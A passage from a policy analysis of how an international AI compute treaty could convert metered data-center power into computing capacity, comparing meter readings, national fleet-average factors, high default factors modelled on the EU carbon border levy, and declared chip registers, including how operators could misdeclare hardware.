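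An inspector could get around this by choosing the calculation. The operator would run a standard program under observation, and the inspector would divide the number of operations by the energy used to get the site's performance per watt, without learning which chip it uses. None of these experiments tried that. Because the operator wants the site to look inefficient and can easily waste electricity during a test, the result would be a minimum for the site's efficiency.

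### From a reading to a number of chips

A treaty might limit installed capacity, the computing a site could do with everything switched on. To check that limit, an inspector needs to know the chip model and the power the site would draw at full load. An ordinary meter reading shows only the power drawn by the current workload, which doesn't affect installed capacity.

The best evidence on how much this matters is for the H100. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, combined more than 116,000 power readings from eight-chip servers during nine training jobs. No job averaged more than 76 percent of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a server's power from the type of AI model and the number of operations in each training step. Its energy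 estimates were off by 11.4 percent on average, compared with 27 percent for estimates from the chips' rated power and 37 percent for estimates from the server's rated power. On four jobs not used for the fit, the error was 5.4 percent.

This improves power predictions for anyone who knows the chip and the job. An inspector has to work backward from the power reading to the chip and the job, and the equation works badly in that direction because power levels off as the work increases. Near the top of the curve, ten times as many operations per step raise the predicted power by only about 1 percent, far less than the equation's error. The readings also vary for reasons that the equation leaves out. One fine-tuning job averaged 7.7 kilowatts per server on eight servers and 5.9 on 64, with the same number of operations per server in each step. The larger run, however, lasted only about two minutes.

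The same data show how uncertain the number of chips would be at a site that is known to use only H100 servers. Suppose the meter reads 100 megawatts:

| What the servers are doing | Power per server (kW) | H100 chips at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test at maximum use | 8.4 | 95,000 |
| Most power-hungry training job | 7.8 | 103,000 |
| Least power-hungry training job | 4.6 | 174,000 |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 444,000 |

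A site would not realistically leave 444,000 expensive chips idle, and the least demanding job was a small image classifier that used the chips poorly. The first two rows better represent a busy site, and they differ by only 8 percent. Inspectors could remove even that difference by asking for a test at full load. They would still learn only the minimum number of chips, because an operator can leave some servers off.

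Electric utilities already face a version of this problem. Newkirk and colleagues quote a grid planner who asked about a site advertised as 100 megawatts, "how much demand is that really?" The answer depends on how the site's actual power draw compares with its rated power, which cooling system it uses, and how much of it is finished. A treaty would need to define megawatts more carefully than the industry does.

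### Recognizing training

A meter is better at showing what kind of work a site does. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and pause about once a second to exchange results. Power falls by about 30 percent during each pause. Serving a model to users doesn't produce this shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power draw of whole data centers to test whether a meter at the site's supply could detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they used a sonar method for tracking a tone as its frequency changes. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a dominant training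 run. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second.

Only one of eight evasion strategies substantially reduced detection. At its strongest, it hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but the method still detected 87 percent of runs over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. In tests with a very small language model, the strategy also required 93 percent more computing to train the model equally well. It is not known whether a frontier model would require as large an increase.

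The recordings are simulated, and the simulation of training is better supported than the simulation of serving, which the researchers designed themselves and could not check against measurements. So the work only partly fills the gap in false-alarm rates that Ansari pointed out in April 2026. The method also responds to any regular rhythm, and large batches of automated requests to a model may have one. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, as could the power smoothing that Nvidia described at Hot Chips. An operator might install batteries simply to protect the grid, and an inspector could respond with a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

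For a cap on all AI computing, whether a site trains models or serves them would matter only if the treaty used different conversion factors for the two, to allow for Huawei's relative strength in memory. Kimpson and colleagues say that finding the rhythm does not show how large a run is. An inspector would need the total energy to work that out, and would again face the problem of β.

### Could the signal identify the chip?

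The power signal might contain traces of the hardware. The same paper reports that the A100's power-management system adds a slow ripple, between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles per second, whenever the load varies. If other chip models had ripples at other frequencies, a meter could in principle distinguish them. This would probably fail at a large site, because the chips' ripples are not in step and partly cancel. Their sum should grow only with the square root of the number of chips. For 10,000 chips, the combined ripple would be about 100 times that of one chip, while a training rhythm shared by all of them would be 10,000 times as large as on one chip.

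Measurements close to the chip are much more detailed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23 hours of work. The method compares the current with an earlier recording of the declared work and raises an alarm when the two differ. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours. The earlier recording has to be complete and honest. When it left out the idle state, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle.

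A different model of chip might also fail to match the recording, so the same method could perhaps detect that an operator had replaced the hardware. Kimpson did not test this, and it would be an odd way to check, since anyone close enough to clamp a probe onto a chip's cable can usually look at the chip. There is also some evidence that training looks similar on different hardware. Kimpson cites work by Rahman and Tajdari, who used chips' own sensors to recognize training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. That is encouraging for detecting training, but it suggests that the most useful features of the signal are shared across chips.

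### Racks and cooling

How a site distributes power among its racks may be a better clue to its chips than the power signal. CloudMatrix averages 35 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 averages 145. A 100-megawatt site would have about 2,900 CloudMatrix racks or 690 Nvidia racks. An inspector could tell which by metering each rack, or perhaps roughly from the size of the building.

It works less well when other products are included. The table uses the specifications from the previous section and assumes four H100 servers or three Atlas 650E servers per rack.

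| System | Power per rack (kW) | H100-equivalents at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 35 | 54,000 |
| Nvidia H100 servers | 41 | 78,000 |
| Huawei Atlas 650E servers | 44 | 24,000 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | about 100 | 31,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 145 | 125,000 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 180–220 | 132,000–162,000 |

A rack that draws around 40 kilowatts could belong to any of the first three systems, even though their computing at the same power differs more than threefold. An operator who declared H100 servers as Atlas 650Es would have more than three times the computing they declared, with a very similar power reading on every rack. The newest large systems are also closer in power draw than the 2025 pair. A Vera Rubin rack draws about twice as much as an Atlas 950 cabinet, whereas a GB200 rack draws four times as much as a CloudMatrix rack.

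High power density is more informative than low density. A rack that draws 145 kilowatts is not part of a standard CloudMatrix, so that reading would show that a site declared to be all CloudMatrix has GB200 racks. A low reading proves much less, because an operator can leave a rack partly empty or run it below full power. Averages over a whole hall are even weaker evidence, since empty floor space lowers them.

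A building's cooling system also gives only limited evidence about its chips. Very dense racks need liquid cooling, so a hall cooled only by air probably does not contain GB200 racks. But it could contain H100s, air-cooled B200s or Atlas 650Es, which range from 24,000 to 127,000 H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts. Liquid cooling does not identify one vendor or generation either. According to Newkirk and colleagues, Meta redesigned its data centers around it in 2023, when the H100 was Nvidia's leading chip. They also note that liquid cooling can replace server fans, which count toward the IT load, so the same chips may give different power readings in different buildings.

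Cooling equipment helps identify large sites in satellite images, but from outside it mostly shows how much heat they produce. A megawatt of electricity becomes a megawatt of heat in any chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately treat all AI chips alike in their analysis. The rack figures in the table are specifications and estimates, and using them to identify chips is conjecture. Testing it would require rack-level readings from sites with known hardware, including Chinese ones. Without such readings, construction dates and public reports probably reveal more about what a building contains than its power meter does. They were enough to tell the generations apart at Horinger.

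## National averages and default factors: correcting without data from each site

If power readings cannot identify a site's chips, a treaty can base its conversion factor on data from outside the site. Negotiators could estimate a national average from the chips a country has made and bought, or set a default factor that assumes every site runs the most efficient hardware on the market until its operator proves otherwise. Both methods need some information about chips, but neither starts with an inventory of each building.

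### The fleet average

The fleet average is a country's total computing speed divided by the total power of the same chips:

fleet average = (Σ n(m) × c(m)) ÷ (Σ n(m) × p(m))

Here n(m) is the number of chips of model m in use nationally, c(m) is the rated speed of each chip, and p(m) is the power each chip draws, including its share of server and networking power. To find n(m), an analyst adds up domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips, then subtracts chips that operators have retired or never plugged in. Multiplying the national average by the country's metered IT load gives the country's total computing.

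The average depends only on the proportions between chip models. If an analyst underestimates the number of every model by half, the average stays the same, and the total power still comes from the meters. An inaccurate count of the chip stock can therefore still give a good enough conversion factor.

Suppose a country runs only CloudMatrix 384 systems, which provide 0.54 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, and GB200 NVL72 racks, which provide 1.24. If negotiators believe the Nvidia racks use 20 percent of the power, they will calculate a fleet average of 0.68. If the true share is 30 percent, the average should be 0.75, and the treaty understates the country's computing by a little under 10 percent. That leaves about 71,000 H100-equivalents uncounted per gigawatt, not much less than the whole Horinger campus has today. With Vera Rubin racks and Atlas 950 cabinets, the same ten-point error would understate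 computing by 16 to 18 percent, because those two systems differ more in computing per kilowatt.

The average is much less accurate for a single site. A 100-megawatt site with only NVL72 racks has 124 exaFLOP/s, but using the average gives 68, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. A site with only CloudMatrix systems has 54, so the average overstates it by 26 percent. These errors cancel in the national sum, so a fleet average can support a national ceiling, but not any limit the treaty also sets on the size of individual data centers.

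### What China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, is the most detailed public estimate of how many chips of each model China has. It bases its counts on company reports, sales data and evidence of smuggling.

| Source of chips | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | |
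| Nine other Chinese makers | 1.2 million | 204,000 | |
| **All Chinese chips** | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 435,000 | 217,000 | |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 | |
| **All legal imports** | 2.0 million | over 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| **Smuggled chips** | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| **Chips rented abroad** | no count | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
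| **Total** | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds. Most of these chips, like the H100, are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so 16-bit figures would be similar. ChinaTalk also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in a separate analysis, which started from the computing that Chinese models need for training and use. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

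The table also shows why an average based on vendors' names would fail. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export limits, and it has only 15 percent of an H100's speed. The chip alone is rated at 400 watts, or about 2.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 1.84 kilowatts with all other equipment included. Nvidia's most common chip in China is therefore less efficient at arithmetic than Huawei's system, and an analyst who applied the factor for NVL72 racks to all Nvidia hardware in China would badly overstate its computing capacity.

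Market data often leave out this distinction. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-center AI chips fell to 34 percent and Huawei's reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), citing the research firm IDC. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), puts Nvidia's shipments at 678,000 chips and notes that IDC did not break them down by product. Those chips would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, and 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Neither extreme is likely, but a treaty body would need the figures by model.

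### Smuggled chips and the size of the error

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's stock to estimate, and they matter out of proportion to their number because smugglers prefer the best chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts with about 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles. Much of the range comes from the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

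Epoch AI counts 23 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power, mainly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Trade records are another check that doesn't require access to data centers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. However, it is hard to tell from customs figures in dollars which chips were inside the servers.

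A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty affects the fleet average. It uses ChinaTalk's figures for legal and Chinese-made chips and leaves out chips abroad. It assumes that the legal and Chinese-made chips are all as efficient as CloudMatrix, and that smuggled chips draw one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Total in China | Smuggled chips' share of power | Fleet average (petaFLOP/s per kW) |
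|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.65 million | 10% | 0.58 |
| 660,000 | 2.02 million | 21% | 0.63 |
| 1.6 million | 2.96 million | 39% | 0.71 |

The total grows by almost 80 percent from the first row to the last, but the average grows by only 22 percent. A treaty that used the middle factor would overstate China's computing by about 8 percent in the first row and understate it by 11 percent in the last. If the legal and Chinese-made chips need 2.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent instead of 1.84, which is possible with so many H20s among them, the errors grow to about 11 and 16 percent. Even then, metered power with an uncertain average gives a better national total than the chip estimates alone. This holds only if the meters cover every site, because no conversion factor can correct for unmetered power used by smuggled chips at an undeclared site.

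The latest evidence points toward the higher end. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A figure in gigawatts is convenient because the fleet average weights chips by power. If this figure refers to IT load, it implies about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. However, it dates from December 2026, while the table's figures stop at the end of 2025.

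ChinaTalk also does not subtract chips that have burned out, and the oldest A100s in its count date from 2020. If operators retire their least efficient chips first, an average efficiency that still includes those chips will be too low and will understate the country's computing.

The American average should be easier to estimate, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Their purchase records would provide most of the data needed. Public estimates would need adjusting before they could be used to calculate power shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its power figures on chip ratings alone and notes that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much.

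### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may have access to in foreign data centers. Many of these data centers are in Southeast Asia and have more efficient chips than most sites in China. A meter in Malaysia would record the power a data center there uses, but the treaty has to specify which country's cap that power counts against.

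If power use counts toward the cap of the country where the chips are located, a Chinese company can escape its country's cap by renting in a state outside the agreement. If it counts toward the cap of the customer's country, the host has to report who uses its machines, and the treaty must subtract foreign customers' power use from the host's total to avoid counting it twice. The rented chips also need their own factor because they are unusually efficient. Applying China's domestic average of about 0.63 would count a rented GB200 rack at half its real computing capacity.

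American export law now contains a possible model. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to a data center they know will provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold for significant computing is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which draw less than a megawatt. The rule counts data centers that share work through a network together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a large contract between linked buildings.

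A treaty could use the same test of nationality for rented power. But the test would rely on customer records instead of meters, and those records are commercially sensitive. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

### When operators replace their chips

Once a treaty fixes a fleet average, every operator in the country has a reason to install chips that are more efficient than average. Replacing CloudMatrix systems with NVL72 racks at a 100-megawatt site would raise its computing capacity from 54 to 124 exaFLOP/s, but its capacity as calculated under the treaty would stay at 68 exaFLOP/s.

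Revising the factor corrects the national total, but it weakens the incentive to replace chips without removing it. In a country with an IT load of three gigawatts, that one replacement would raise the true average by about 3.5 percent. After the revision, every operator would have to give up a little power to stay under the ceiling. The operator who replaced the chips would still have more than twice as much computing as before. A government could prevent this by dividing its allowance according to each site's real efficiency, but it would need data from each site, at least for its own use.

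Estimates of China's chip stock need frequent revision because the stock changes quickly. Going by IDC's figures, suppliers shipped about two million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk counted about 4.8 million in the country in total, so the stock may have grown by two fifths in six months. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to add 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, about as many as ChinaTalk counted from all Chinese chipmakers combined.

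Decisions in Washington can change the mix even faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. If three million of them drew the rated power of H100 servers, 1.28 kilowatts per chip, they would raise China's fleet average in the rough calculation above from 0.63 to about 0.71. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that an American crackdown on smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would raise the ratio of American to Chinese computing in 2027 from 6 to 12.

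A treaty therefore seems to need the factor revised at least once a year. A better rule might be to revise it whenever any major chip type's estimated share of power moves by five percentage points. With CloudMatrix and NVL72 systems, a shift of that size changes the result by about 5 percent.

### Assuming the most efficient chip

A default factor puts the burden of proof on the operator. The treaty treats each metered kilowatt as if it powered the most efficient system available, and an operator with less efficient hardware can ask for a lower factor by showing what the site contains.

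With the 2025 systems, the default would be 1.24 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt. A 100-megawatt CloudMatrix site whose operator discloses nothing would count as 124 exaFLOP/s toward its country's ceiling, although it has only 54. If the operator proves what the site runs, the count falls to 54, and the country can add another 131 megawatts of the same hardware. An operator with NVL72 racks has nothing to gain from an inspection, and none is needed, because the default is already right for that site.

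Someone still has to check the evidence. If it is genuine and the default factor keeps up with new chips, the treaty's estimate of a declared site's computing can be too high but not too low, whatever the operator chooses to reveal.

A fleet average does not have this property if operators may replace it with their own data. Suppose the treaty's default is the average of 0.68 in the example country, where Nvidia racks use 20 percent of the power. The CloudMatrix operators would prove that their factor is 0.54, while the Nvidia operators would accept 0.68, far below their real 1.24. The official count would then be 17 percent below the country's actual computing, even though every operator's statement was true. A fleet average therefore has to apply to all sites or none, and a system in which operators may choose to submit their own data needs a default well above the average.

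### Europe's carbon border levy

The European Union already runs a system of this kind for imported goods. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers of steel, cement, fertilizer and some other products for the greenhouse gases released in making them. Since January 1, 2026, importers have been able to report either the factory's actual emissions or a default value from an official table. Emissions are comparable to computing under a power cap because the regulator wants to count all of them and the producer wants to be charged for less.

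According to the recitals of the regulation that sets the defaults (reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, 2025), the levy would fail in its purpose if importers could use defaults lower than their real emissions. For most goods, the default is the country of origin's average plus a mark-up to cover factories dirtier than that average. O'Melveny gives the mark-up as 10 percent for 2026, 20 percent for 2027 and 30 percent from 2028, though the recitals provide for a lower one for fertilizers. Where the EU lacks reliable data, the default can be the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions.

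One of the regulation's rules is similar to assuming the most efficient chip. When steelmakers or other producers cannot say where a material they bought came from, the regulation applies the value of the country with the highest emissions for that material. Otherwise, a producer could avoid a high default by claiming not to know the origin. In the same way, an operator who will not say which chips a site runs should not get a looser power cap than one who admits to running the most efficient chips.

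To use actual data instead of default values, a producer must monitor each factory, assign the emissions to particular processes and goods, and have an accredited verifier confirm the result. According to Accountancy Europe (2026), the first verification always requires a physical visit, but later visits can be virtual under certain conditions. A producer may also combine actual and default values. But according to Eurometal's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, a producer that uses a default for a material cannot use actual data for anything further up that material's supply chain.

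The importer pays the levy, but the foreign producer has the data. In *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*, Bolotova reports a large sale of Indian steel at around $510 a tonne, with the buyer bearing the risk of the levy. Another buyer put the levy at over €200 a tonne and said the price "doesn't look so sexy anymore". Such buyers have a strong reason to choose suppliers with verified data. A cleaner-than-average producer therefore gains by volunteering its data, as an operator of inefficient chips would under a default factor.

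The system is too new to show how many producers will do so, since importers file their first annual declarations in 2027. According to Europalov, a correcting act in 2026 has already added values missing for products from countries such as Zambia and Zimbabwe and removed columns that could cause rounding errors. The Commission must also review the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027. According to EY (2025), it has proposed measures against false emission figures and against companies that rearrange their supply chains to get a lower default. A treaty with the same default for every country would at least remove the incentive to rearrange supply chains in this way.

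The European mark-ups would be too small for AI chips. Adding 30 percent to the example country's average gives 0.88 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, which still understates an all-NVL72 site by 29 percent. If the CloudMatrix operators proved their lower factor and the Nvidia operators reported nothing, the national total would be 11 percent too low. The mark-up would have to be 83 percent to cover the Nvidia sites, which would make the default equal to their factor.

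### Why China might refuse

The EU can impose its defaults because foreign producers want access to its market, but a power cap needs China to sign, and China would have good reasons to object to this starting assumption.

The rule has the same terms for both countries, but it would assume that Chinese sites have chips that American law forbids Nvidia to sell them, and China would have to admit inspectors to prove otherwise. The United States would lose little by keeping its newest data centers closed to inspectors. It would have to disclose its older ones to get full credit, because a default of 1.24 overstates the efficiency of H100 servers by about 60 percent at their rated power. Most of the inspections would still probably take place in China.

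Some Chinese operators would also have more to hide than their efficiency. Proof of a site's contents could reveal how many chips Huawei can make, which laboratories get them, or where smuggled hardware came from. The default lets operators withhold that proof, but it can use up extra allowance. If China kept a tenth of its power load closed to inspection and those sites had the country's average mix of chips, the extra allowance used would equal about 10 percent of the country's computing. For a site full of smuggled Blackwell chips, it would be close to zero, because the default is about right for those chips.

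China might accept a national default above its estimated average but below the best Nvidia system. That would require fewer inspections and offend China less, but its most efficient sites would benefit from not disclosing their chips. Alternatively, the parties could agree on the fleet average for existing sites and apply the high default only to new ones, where operators can document chips as they arrive. This would probably be easier to accept, but it would leave the existing chip stock uncertain.

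### The chip data that remain necessary

A fleet average requires each chip model's share of power nationwide. Production records, customs data and smuggling estimates can supply this without inspectors entering data centers, if they are updated at least once a year. Counting rented chips also requires customer records from the host countries. A default factor requires the specifications of the best system on the market, which are public. It requires the chip mix only at sites whose operators want a lower charge, but those would include most sites in China, so the default could still produce something close to a Chinese chip inventory.

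National production figures can also limit false claims at individual sites. ChinaTalk estimates 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 430,000 in 2026. Together, these chips would draw about 1.6 gigawatts in CloudMatrix systems. If Chinese operators claimed the CloudMatrix factor for a total of two gigawatts, some of them would have to be wrong, even if their paperwork looked sound. The total would not identify which ones, and Huawei could weaken the test by overstating its output.

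## Declared chip lists: the draft superintelligence agreement and its H100-equivalents

Inspectors need information about individual sites to find out which operators have misreported their hardware, and the most direct way to get it is to make every operator list its chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty based on such lists in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their aim is far more ambitious than a power cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades.

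Other proposals rely on chip lists too. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where chips are.

### Training limits and the register

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must submit the code and data in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. The three similar proposals that also set numerical limits start their bans higher, at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations.

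Inspectors can only enforce such limits if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires operators to keep any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) in a declared facility that is open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are connected by network links faster than 25 gigabits per second.

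Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents because few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft gives the CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200 NVL72 as examples, and a single one of either is far above the threshold.

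Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of all chips in these clusters, listing their location, type, quantity and network connections, plus serial numbers where available. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would stay on the register until that body had certified its destruction. New chips would be tracked from the factory.

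Power has a small role in this system. The draft lists six ways to check what declared chips are doing, and one of them is measuring power, heat and network traffic. The others include resident inspectors, cameras and rerunning the declared work.

The draft requires this much information because its training limits are so low. At half its rated 8-bit speed, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. No power cap that left a large data center running could enforce that limit, so inspectors have to check how the chips are used. An efficiency-adjusted power cap only limits how much computing a country can do in total, so it might work with a much shorter declaration.

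### How unlike chips become H100-equivalents

Converting a chip list into H100-equivalents takes only the number of chips of each model and their rated speeds:

H100-equivalents = Σ (number of chips of model m × speed of model m) ÷ 989 teraFLOP/s

An Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix system does about 781 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, so it counts as 0.79 H100-equivalents. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 NVL72 rack does 2,500 and counts as 2.5. The 384 chips in a CloudMatrix therefore come to 303 H100-equivalents, and the 72 chips in an NVL72 come to 182. If only speed is counted, an operator could keep 20 Ascends or six Blackwells outside the monitored facilities.

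This formula does not include energy use. Ten thousand H100-equivalents count the same whether they are Vera Rubin racks drawing 6 to 8 megawatts or Atlas 950 cabinets drawing about 32 megawatts. A treaty based on chip lists therefore avoids the dispute over performance per watt. It still has to settle how to measure a chip's speed, and the draft leaves a gap on that point.

The draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits or as a score of 15,824 in total processing performance, the American export-control measure that multiplies speed by number of bits. For the H100 and the GB200, the two definitions agree, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. They disagree for Nvidia's newest rack, which is more than four times as fast in the 8-bit format FP8 as at 16 bits:

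| System | H100-equivalents, from 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents, from total processing performance in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 182 | 182 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 291 | 637 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, one cabinet | 31 | 30 |

A Vera Rubin rack could count as 291 or 637 H100-equivalents, depending on which number format the formula uses, and the draft does not specify one. The choice barely changes the count for Huawei's chips, so China would want the higher figure for Nvidia and the United States the lower one. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. An annex could specify the format in one sentence, and an efficiency-adjusted power cap would need to specify it too.

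The draft defines the size of training runs more carefully. It counts the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

Scher and colleagues think memory matters less than speed, but they added a separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes to prevent secret training spread over many small clusters. This limit affects some chips much more than others. Fourteen of Nvidia's slow H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed it with a combined speed of about two H100-equivalents. Ten H200s would also exceed it, because each has 141 gigabytes instead of the H100's 80.

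Like a conversion factor based on rated speed, the conversion also ignores software and the quality of the connections between chips.

### Declaring only the shares

Under an efficiency-adjusted power cap, an operator could declare only each hardware model's share of a site's power, which is far less than the draft agreement requires. For example, it might declare that 80 percent of the power goes to CloudMatrix systems and 20 percent to GB200 racks, which gives a factor of 0.68 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, as in the earlier fleet average. The treaty body would not need serial numbers, network plans or an update each time a chip fails.

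However, the meter cannot confirm the shares. If a site has A Ascends drawing 1.46 kilowatts each and B Blackwells drawing 2.01, a reading of 100 megawatts means that

1.46 × A + 2.01 × B = 100,000 kilowatts

This single equation has two unknowns and thousands of solutions. Removing each Blackwell chip frees enough power for 1.38 more Ascends. The solutions below all give the same reading.

| Blackwell share of power | Ascend chips | Blackwell chips | Computing speed (exaFLOP/s) |
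|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69,000 | 0 | 54 |
| 20% | 55,000 | 9,900 | 68 |
| 50% | 34,000 | 25,000 | 89 |
| 100% | 0 | 50,000 | 124 |

Each additional chip model adds another unknown, and so does the site's fixed overhead. Kimpson and colleagues model a meter reading as the sum of that overhead and the power used by the AI work.

Knowing the total number of chips would supply a second equation, but the result would be very sensitive to errors in the assumed power draw. Suppose the inspector knows that the site in the second row has 64,900 chips. If the chips draw exactly what their specifications suggest, the two equations correctly give 9,900 Blackwells. If they all draw 5 percent less, the meter reads 95 megawatts, and the same calculation gives only about 1,000. Actual power draw can easily differ from the specifications by more than 5 percent.

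Even perfect measurements would not be enough for some pairs of chips. The H100 and H200 are both rated at 700 watts, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) confirms, so swapping them changes neither the chip count nor the rated power. The swap would not matter for a cap on arithmetic speed, because the two chips are equally fast, but it would matter for a limit on memory, where they differ.

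### A Huawei site with Nvidia chips

An operator gains the most from a false declaration by claiming to have only inefficient hardware. Suppose a treaty allows a site 124 exaFLOP/s, the speed of GB200 racks drawing 100 megawatts. The operator declares that the site runs only CloudMatrix systems and therefore gets an allowance of 231 megawatts, enough to run 413 of those systems with a total of 159,000 Ascend chips.

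In fact, the operator has installed 1,590 GB200 racks with 115,000 Blackwell chips. The racks also draw 231 megawatts, so the site passes the meter check, but they perform 287 exaFLOP/s, 2.3 times the permitted computing. The surplus is about 165,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's whole Horinger campus. If the operator declared Atlas 950 cabinets but installed Vera Rubin racks, the site would have 4.2 to 5.1 times the permitted computing at 16 bits.

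Few Chinese operators could do this on such a scale. The site would need 290,000 H100-equivalents of restricted chips, over two fifths of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. Substituting only some of the chips is more plausible and still worthwhile. The site would exceed its limit by 13 percent if a tenth of its power went to GB200 racks, and by 33 percent if a quarter did. An operator with smuggled chips has another reason to declare them as Huawei's, since declaring them honestly would mean admitting to having them.

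American operators could use the same trick without smuggling. Many own several generations of Nvidia hardware, and at rated power an H100 server does about half as much computing per kilowatt as a Vera Rubin rack. A site that declared only H100s but ran Vera Rubin racks would have 1.7 to 2.1 times its permitted computing. The company could make the declaration look plausible by showing genuine receipts for H100s it had since moved or unplugged.

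### Power accounting

A power meter is more useful when the operator has declared how many chips of each model are in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a check that they call power accounting. The inspector calculates the expected draw from the types and numbers of declared chips, then compares it with the measured draw:

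unexplained power = measured power − Σ (number of chips of model m × power per chip of model m)

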